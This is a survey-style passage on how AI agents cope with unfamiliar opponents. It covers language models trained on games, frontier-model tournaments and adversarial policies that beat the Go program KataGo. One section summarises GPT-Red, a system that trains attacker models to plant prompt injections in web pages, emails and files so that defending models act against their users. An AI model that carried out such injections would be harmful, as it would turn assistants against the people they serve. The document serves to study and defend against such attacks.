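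Language models can also shape each other's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small models (Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters). One model updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, received a written tally of all earlier outcomes and updated its weights only after every five episodes, a period that included several of its opponent's updates. The shaper learnt to steer its opponent towards outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, and towards cooperation in a stag hunt. The main evaluation paired each shaper with the opponent it had trained with, so it did not test whether a shaper could steer a new learner.

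## Using language models as strategic players

Most of the agents described so far needed long training, or a solver's full calculation, before they could play a game. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and choose a move at once. Some researchers have proposed replacing specialised agents with a general language model, which could reason about each new situation and opponent. A model that really worked out its moves by reasoning would have no training opponents to overfit to.

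### Teaching by worked example

Gandhi and colleagues made an early case for this idea in 2023. They put two solved games in the prompt of a language model, Codex, without changing its weights. Each solution demonstrated search (going through the actions each player could take) and valuation (working out what each outcome is worth to each player). For games with hidden information, the examples also demonstrated belief tracking, in which a player uses the other player's actions to infer what it cannot see.

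The main test used 35 two-player games in which each player had two actions. The games covered seven types, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with five sets of payoffs for each type. The table shows how often the model chose the best action when the players moved at the same time, when they took turns, and in longer games that combined the two.

| Prompt | Simultaneous | Taking turns | Two stages |
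|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10 of 35 | 21 of 35 | 9 of 30 |
| No examples, told to think step by step | 17 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 11 of 30 |
| Two examples with answers only | 13 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 8 of 30 |
| Two examples with full reasoning | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 27 of 30 |

Without examples, the model did worse on the simultaneous games than guessing, which would get about half of them right. The worked examples also helped with goals they did not contain. When the model had to maximise the other player's payoff instead of its own, its score rose from 1 of 35 to 35 of 35 with the examples. Games with more players or actions were too long for the model to handle all at once, but it solved them when the researchers let it pass parts of the search to fresh copies of itself.

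The opponent in these games never changed. The instructions told the model that it faced a naive player, who picks the action with the highest average payoff as if the other side chose at random. In a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3, the naive player values the stag at 2 on average and the hare at 3, so it hunts the hare. The model's correct answer is therefore the hare too. Against an opponent who expected cooperation and hunted the stag, the correct answer would be the stag. The experiment tested whether the model could handle new games, payoffs and goals, but did not require it to learn anything about its opponent.

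A smaller experiment came closer to testing new opponents. Eleven people bargained with the model over hats, books and balls, and neither side knew how much the other valued each item. Each person played three rounds against each of three versions of the model. The version with all three kinds of reasoning averaged 7.6 points, the version without belief tracking averaged 6.7, and the version whose examples contained no reasoning averaged 4.8. Inferring what a stranger wants seems to have helped, but each average comes from only about 33 negotiations.

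### Self-play with a win-or-loss reward

Later researchers have trained language models on games directly, which brings back the problem of choosing training opponents. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move, and receives a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game.

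One seat is often better than the other, so the same result can be a success in one and a failure in the other. The training method keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the rewards in each game $G$ and seat $p$, and judges a result $R$ by the difference:

$$A = R - b_{G,p}$$

Training subtracts each player's average score from the result of the game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for that player and 0.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

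Liu and colleagues tested the resulting model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an opponent it had not met in self-play. The table shows the average win rate across the three training games and the win rates in three new games. The middle row is the developer's standard instruction-tuned version of the same model.

| Model | Training games | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.2% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
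| Instruction-trained model | 49.1% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Base model after self-play | 47.1% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

Self-play greatly improved the base model, but ordinary instruction training alone improved it nearly as much. Part of the gain from self-play may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form. The difference between the last two rows, 2 to 9 percentage points in the new games, can more plausibly be credited to self-play.

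Results against one test opponent can also mislead. A version trained only on the negotiation game won 98.6 per cent of its Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.1 per cent against versions trained on tic-tac-toe and on poker.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random player made the model worse, while training against either of two other language models helped at first and then levelled off. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games against that opponent at step 16 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the first model was exploiting its opponent, and the steady one as a sign that the self-play model was still learning. Win rates alone can't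 establish either claim, because a rising rate may reflect real progress, and self-play rates stay near 50 per cent whether or not the model is improving. The self-play model's better results on the shared tests of games and reasoning are stronger evidence.

### MARSHAL's fixed expert

*MARSHAL* trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game. The reward was the game's score, with small adjustments for correctly formatted and concise answers. The training method credited each move with the rewards that followed it, and compared the total with the average for the same seat. The test opponents were search programs in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and exact or approximate equilibrium players in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. A model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 per cent in Leduc hold'em and 22.9 per cent in a larger version of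 Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on. However, the Hanabi test paired the model with a copy of itself rather than an unfamiliar partner.

The study also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. In tic-tac-toe, the expert was a search program that simulates 100 continuations before each move. The table shows scores for models trained only on tic-tac-toe, on a scale from 0 (the worst result observed) to 100 (the best possible). Where two scores are given, they are for moving first and moving second, respectively.

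| Test game | Trained by self-play | Trained against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Larger Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The expert was also one of the test opponents in tic-tac-toe, so the model that trained against it had an advantage in the first row. The other rows change the game, and no row tests the models at tic-tac-toe against an independent opponent that neither had met. The results therefore do not measure how much either model would lose to such an opponent, but they do suggest that training against one expert produced a narrower skill, except in the second seat in Leduc hold'em.

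The poker version of the experiment is harder to interpret. A model trained against an equilibrium player scored slightly worse than the self-play model in Kuhn poker, even though it had trained against the test opponent. It scored 0 in all five other games. *MARSHAL* attributes this to overfitting, but an equilibrium opponent also gives a learner little guidance. The scores of exactly 0 might mean that the model could no longer produce usable moves in those games, which would be a more basic failure than overfitting to an opponent.

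### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A win or a loss says little about which part of a model's reasoning was sound. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, reward a model for understanding its opponent. Before each move, the model writes down four things:

1. what the opponent was trying to do with its last move,
2. what the opponent expects the model to do now,
3. what the model itself intends,
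4. what the opponent will do next.

Another copy of the original model compares the first two answers with what the opponent actually wrote, and the fourth with the opponent's next move. The average of the three comparisons is a score between 0 and 1. During training, the model generates several sets of answers for the same turn. A multiple of the difference between each set's score and the average score of all the sets is added to the usual signal from the game's result. The opponent's reasoning affects the model only through this reward, and the model plays without access to that reasoning after training.

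He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on the same three games as *MARSHAL* and tested it against the same kinds of opponent. Against an equilibrium player in Kuhn poker, one of the training games, their model scored 94.0 moving first and 90.5 moving second on a normalised scale, while the MARSHAL model scored 75.1 and 73.9. In Leduc hold'em, which neither model had trained on, the scores were much closer, with 70.1 and 66.6 for their model and 66.4 and 69.2 for the MARSHAL model. Much of the advantage was therefore specific to the training game.

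The method also shares a risk with self-play. The model learns to predict the thoughts of the opponent it trains with, so it could earn the reward by learning that opponent's habits. The test scores measure game results, not whether the model's predictions stay accurate against an opponent it has not met. Pairing models from separate training runs would be a simple way to check this.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, started from the SPIRAL method and its three games, and had GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning. One rating, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general principles, such as comparing expected values, than for rules of thumb about a particular game. The other, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and rewards reasoning that deepens, stays coherent and adapts to the opponent over the course of a game. The training signal becomes

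$$A' = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $A$ is the original signal from the game's result. This has an odd consequence. If a model loses after reasoning in purely game-specific terms, $\varphi$ is 0 and the loss does not count against it, while a loss after abstract reasoning counts in full.

Feng and colleagues wanted reasoning that transfers beyond games, so most of their tests were in mathematics, general reasoning and coding. They also tested their model in three new games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its win rate was 0.35 in Snake, 0.96 in Pig Dice and 0.80 in Truth and Deception, compared with 0.15, 0.76 and 0.72 for their own run of the SPIRAL method. They report ten matches per game, but ten matches cannot produce a win rate of 0.96, even if a draw counts as half a win. Their model's scores are also close to the 0.32, 1.00 and 0.84 that Liu and colleagues had published for SPIRAL itself.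 These games therefore provide little evidence that rating the reasoning makes a model better against new opponents.

### Tournaments between frontier models

The models in these training experiments are tiny compared with the best general ones. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran large tournaments in chess, two-player no-limit hold'em and the social deduction game Werewolf among leading models available in February 2026. In the poker tournament, the models played 900,000 hands. They played each sequence of deals twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck. The table shows seven of the models, with chess ratings set so that the weakest player in the tournament has 0.

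| Model | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 933 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 1,009 |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 236 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5.5 | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 1,325 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 |

The model that played chess best lost money at poker, so general ability does not make a model equally good at every game. GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand, which loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The averages also hide large differences between opponents. Grok 4 came third overall because of very large wins over weak players, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

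Chess and poker are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model may play them using memorised solutions. To rule this out, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new two-player card games with hidden information. The games vary in their deck, betting rounds and ways to peek at the opponent's cards. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, at 0.72 chips per game above average, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.45, and the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored −2.56. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large in the eight most complex games as in the full set.

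The researchers also computed equilibria for 27 games. Against equilibrium players, the frontier models earned about as much as an equilibrium player would, while weaker models lost. This is a strong result for models that had never seen the games, and it shows that they avoided most of the mistakes that lose against an equilibrium player. They could still be easy to exploit, since even "always rock" breaks even against an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors. The poker tests of the small trained models have the same limitation.

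Specialised training still gives small agents a large advantage over some general models. For example, the two open-weight models lost to Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens agents.

### Adjusting to an opponent's habits

A language model can use information about an opponent if someone supplies it. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs and sometimes told them the program's strategy. This raised the models' results by about 0.7 chips per game, more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the tournament. Each tournament match was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals, so they had almost no chance to discover an opponent's habits. Writing more about the opponent in their reasoning was not associated with higher winnings.

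The poker tournament in Game Arena gave them that chance. Matches consisted of 100-hand episodes, and the models could read the episode's full history before every decision. They also saw both players' cards after every hand, even when a player folded, which makes an opponent's habits much easier to detect than in ordinary poker. Their instructions were to play close to equilibrium by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent.

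But the published rankings add up winnings over whole episodes, so they combine adaptation with general skill. A model could have won by playing soundly from the first hand and ignoring its opponent. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare winnings early and late in an episode, or repeat the matches with the history removed.

In the strategy game TextCraft, Artiles and colleagues tried something similar to the second test. Before their main tournament, they played each model against itself under different settings. Letting a model keep its own notes during a game helped only 3 of 18 models, while the highest level of reasoning effort was best for 14. The notes could cover anything, including the model's own plans, so this is only indirect evidence about opponents. It suggests that most of these models gained more from extra reasoning about the current position than from their earlier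 notes.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors tournament gives clearer evidence of adaptation. The language model Chinchilla scored well above zero on average against the bots without any training on the game, so it must have picked up patterns in their throws. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that small models can also learn to influence how an opponent learns.

In games where players' interests partly align, a model also has to decide whom to trust. The Concordia contest tested agents in such games. Most entries did not clearly beat a simple baseline, but they all used the same small model.

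### Training against attackers that learn

OpenAI's models face unfamiliar opponents outside games. They read web pages, emails and files, where an attacker can plant text meant to make a model act against its user's wishes. A model that resists every attack from its training may still fail against a new one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an attacking model and several defending models against one another. This training used about as much computation as the main reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

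In each round, the system chooses a task and a defender. The attacker can try drafts on that defender before submitting a final version, and automatic checks reject anything a real attacker could not have done. The attacker earns a reward if the defender fails, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. Both then update their weights.

In a smaller controlled experiment, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a language model with fixed weights, the same kind of model that could try drafts first, and one that learnt alongside the defender. On held-out tests, the defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up most resistant. This matches the pattern in games. However, the learning attackers also became stronger, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from facing a changing opponent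 and how much from facing a stronger one.

The attackers could overfit too. When only the attacker learnt, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others. With a single defender, even one that was also learning, attackers often settled on a few methods. Training against many defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another. In the self-play experiment, later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so there was little sign of the cycling that can affect self-play.

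Wallace and colleagues then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. For testing, they held out the strongest half of a set of its attacks, some complete datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89 per cent in the group where it did best. When GPT-Red made new attacks in scenarios from a 2025 contest, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded. The scenarios were new, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same opponent. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest. These are a more independent test, but people wrote them to beat earlier models, and recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defender.

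## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

Nobody designed the recorded attacks or held-out opponents to beat this particular agent, but a determined attacker can study the finished agent and look for a weakness. The last test before relying on an agent is therefore to freeze it, so that it stops learning, and train a new opponent only to beat it. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary.

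### How to train an adversary

The most thorough tests of this kind used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo searches ahead from those suggestions before it moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against KataGo.

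1. Freeze the agent.
2. Give the adversary a new network with random parameters, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better copy of the agent.
3. Play the adversary against the agent, and train the adversary only on its own moves.
4. Start with an early version of the agent that does not search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passes a set threshold, switch to a later version or allow the agent more search.
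5. Test the finished adversary against the agent at full strength, and record both the win rate and the computing cost.

The fourth step is necessary because a beginner that loses every game has little to learn from. This happened to one of the Melting Pot exploiters.

The adversary also searches ahead. In self-play, a program's search models the opponent with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead uses the agent's network whenever it is the agent's turn. This requires grey-box access, meaning the attacker can run the agent's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has this access. The standard version of the method ignores the agent's search, because simulating it in full would multiply the computation by the number of visits in that search.

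### What success and failure prove

Let $\hat\sigma$ be the adversary's policy. The agent's worst case is at least as bad as its result against this one opponent, so

$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi) \ge v - u(\pi,\hat\sigma)$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is ½. If the adversary wins a share $w$ of the games, the agent scores $1-w$, so the agent's exploitability is at least $w - ½$. An adversary win rate of 97 per cent gives a lower bound of 0.47, and the highest possible exploitability is 0.5.

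A win rate below 50 per cent does not by itself show that an agent is exploitable. One colour always wins at Go when both sides play perfectly, so a policy could have zero exploitability and still lose every game with the other colour, even to a beginner. Such losses would still be alarming, so *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds a second standard, which an agent fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would consistently and deliberately have done much better.

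If the adversary loses, the developer learns only that this training run did not find a winning policy. The first adversary to beat KataGo with heavy search made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. Another, which started from KataGo's own network, did not improve in 50 million training steps. Similarly, if local best response fails to beat a poker agent, another strategy still might.

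An adversary's apparent success also needs checking. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learnt to drag out games until they reached the move limit, where the unfinished board might be scored in its favour. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59 to 22 per cent, and a heavier penalty eliminated them. A developer should also test the adversary against weak players. If it beats the agent but loses to players whom the agent beats easily, it has found a specific weakness in the agent rather than become the better player.

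### Earlier attacks and searches without training

Gleave and colleagues first trained adversarial policies in 2019, against simulated humanoid robots that had learnt two-player contests by self-play. In these environments, an adversary can often win just by causing small changes in its opponent's movements. The robots performed below human level, so they might have been vulnerable because of their limited skill.

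Timbers and colleagues tested a much stronger target in *Approximate exploitability*, which first appeared in 2020. They used a method similar to the one above to train an approximate best response to a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the copy played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

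MADRID, a 2024 method, searches for situations that the agent handles badly instead of training an opponent. In a football game, a situation could be the starting positions of the players and the ball. MADRID uses a quality-diversity search, as Dharna and colleagues did for Car Tag, but it collects these situations rather than strong policies. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, MADRID is fast and does not depend on how the agent is built.

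A weakness in a constructed situation matters only if an opponent can bring it about. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2022 attack by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves to a Go position. The added moves made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An adversary that plays whole games avoids this problem because it reaches every position by legal play.

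### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

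A game of Go ends when both players pass. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

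They repeated the training against this patched version, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness, now known as the cyclic attack. The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which amateurs find easy. But KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. By then the game may have been lost for many moves, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

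The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put at 10 per cent.

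The result complicates the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rare among very strong players. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. This cycle spans several levels of skill, so cycles could still be rare among players of similar strength. But beating strong players doesn't guarantee that an agent will beat weak ones.

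Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves with KataGo's network. A Go expert on the research team learnt the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

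### Why the ring fools the network

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested how the mistake arises, in an explanation he calls an oversimplification (quoted by luigi in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*). The network may judge a group's safety by a procedure like walking along it in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the stones run out. On a ring, the walk would never end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. After four laps, a ring with three liberties would appear to have 12. Wu estimates that the procedure works in more than 99.9 per cent of the positions in natural games, so training would do little to improve it.

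Two kinds of evidence suggest that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that in many positions the misjudgement disappears when he edits the board to break the ring, even if the rest of the fight stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activity differed clearly in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This evidence does not prove that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

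Self-play seems to have given KataGo too little practice with rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' research, Wu says that ordinary capturing fights are common in self-play, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well to rings. Ring positions probably made up far less than a few tenths of a per cent of the training games before developers added them by hand, according to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. Once ring positions reached a few tenths of a per cent, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months.

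Tseng and colleagues suspect a broader problem, that a program explores less when its only opponent is an equally strong copy of itself. This fits the earlier examples of self-play agents that stop meeting certain situations. But the studies include no comparable Go program trained by another method, so their results don't separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general.

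### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table shows the adversaries' win rates at different levels of KataGo's search. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train its target.

| Defence | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
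|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2023 | Cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
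| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Second cyclic, trained separately | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers were the first to build a defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it used a slightly different version of the attack and won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

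Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of the repetition rule applied. The network may have learnt to ignore the rule because it almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless.

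In February 2024, Wu added positions from this "gift" attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The gift adversary's win rate fell from 91 per cent to zero, and the cyclic adversary's fell from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained an older adversary for a further 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. This extra training took less than 1 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own, so an attacker who already had one adversary could produce another with little computing power.

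The second defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the newest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. It still lost a small percentage of these games, although the adversaries played very weakly.

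The final KataGo then faced adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from an early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary and trained against the final KataGo, without access to the versions from earlier rounds. Its training used less than 5 per cent as much compute as its target's, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It also learned a cyclic attack, with an unusually long and complicated ring. It won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

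The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can be misleading. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the adversary from round nine beat every version, even when KataGo searched heavily. A developer who had stopped after round eight could easily have concluded that the defence had worked.

This defence took a lot of compute, mainly to train the attackers. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo to resist them. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66 per cent of its games against the network it started from.

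The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolution might lead the network to learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, and estimate that it reached top human level with 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

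Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a deeper transformer or another design might avoid it. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days, while training the adversary took 2,632 in total, about 410 of them after the switch to the new target, so the experiment does not show that the transformer takes little compute to exploit. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more resistant than a similar-sized convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. That test used known positions, so it could miss weaknesses that a newly trained adversary would find.

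The defences helped in some ways. KataGo can learn to resist any one fixed attack with little compute, and every adversary won less often when KataGo searched more. After the nine rounds, new attacks were much harder to train against heavy search. But at 256 visits, the separately trained adversary passed a 60 per cent win rate after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learnt to beat the undefended KataGo. KataGo also needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

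Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks using less compute, so that KataGo can train against many more of them. They also propose training against a pool of opponents, as in policy-space response oracles, or letting the program keep learning while it is in use. They did not test these ideas on Go.

### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to correct individual weaknesses, with training throughout 2025 to fix blind spots and other misjudgements, according to a note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview online by the end of March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties and the other groups involved in the fight,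 so there are too many combinations to cover with examples. The network seems to need many examples to learn an idea that people can often grasp from a few.

Recent games against people do not settle how well the defences work. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He avoided fights and built up territory in the deciding game, so it tested KataGo's ordinary strength, not its handling of rings. The following month, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he claimed this works even after giving the program nine stones. Wang and colleagues' study includes the same handicap, so he may have been describing the cyclic attack,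 but a livestream remark is weak evidence about KataGo's latest networks.

KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it does not report a test against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness as the older networks, so the change of design alone does not show that KataGo is now safe. The strongest evidence would come from training new adversaries against the 2026 networks, from several starting points and with KataGo searching as much as it does in real use.
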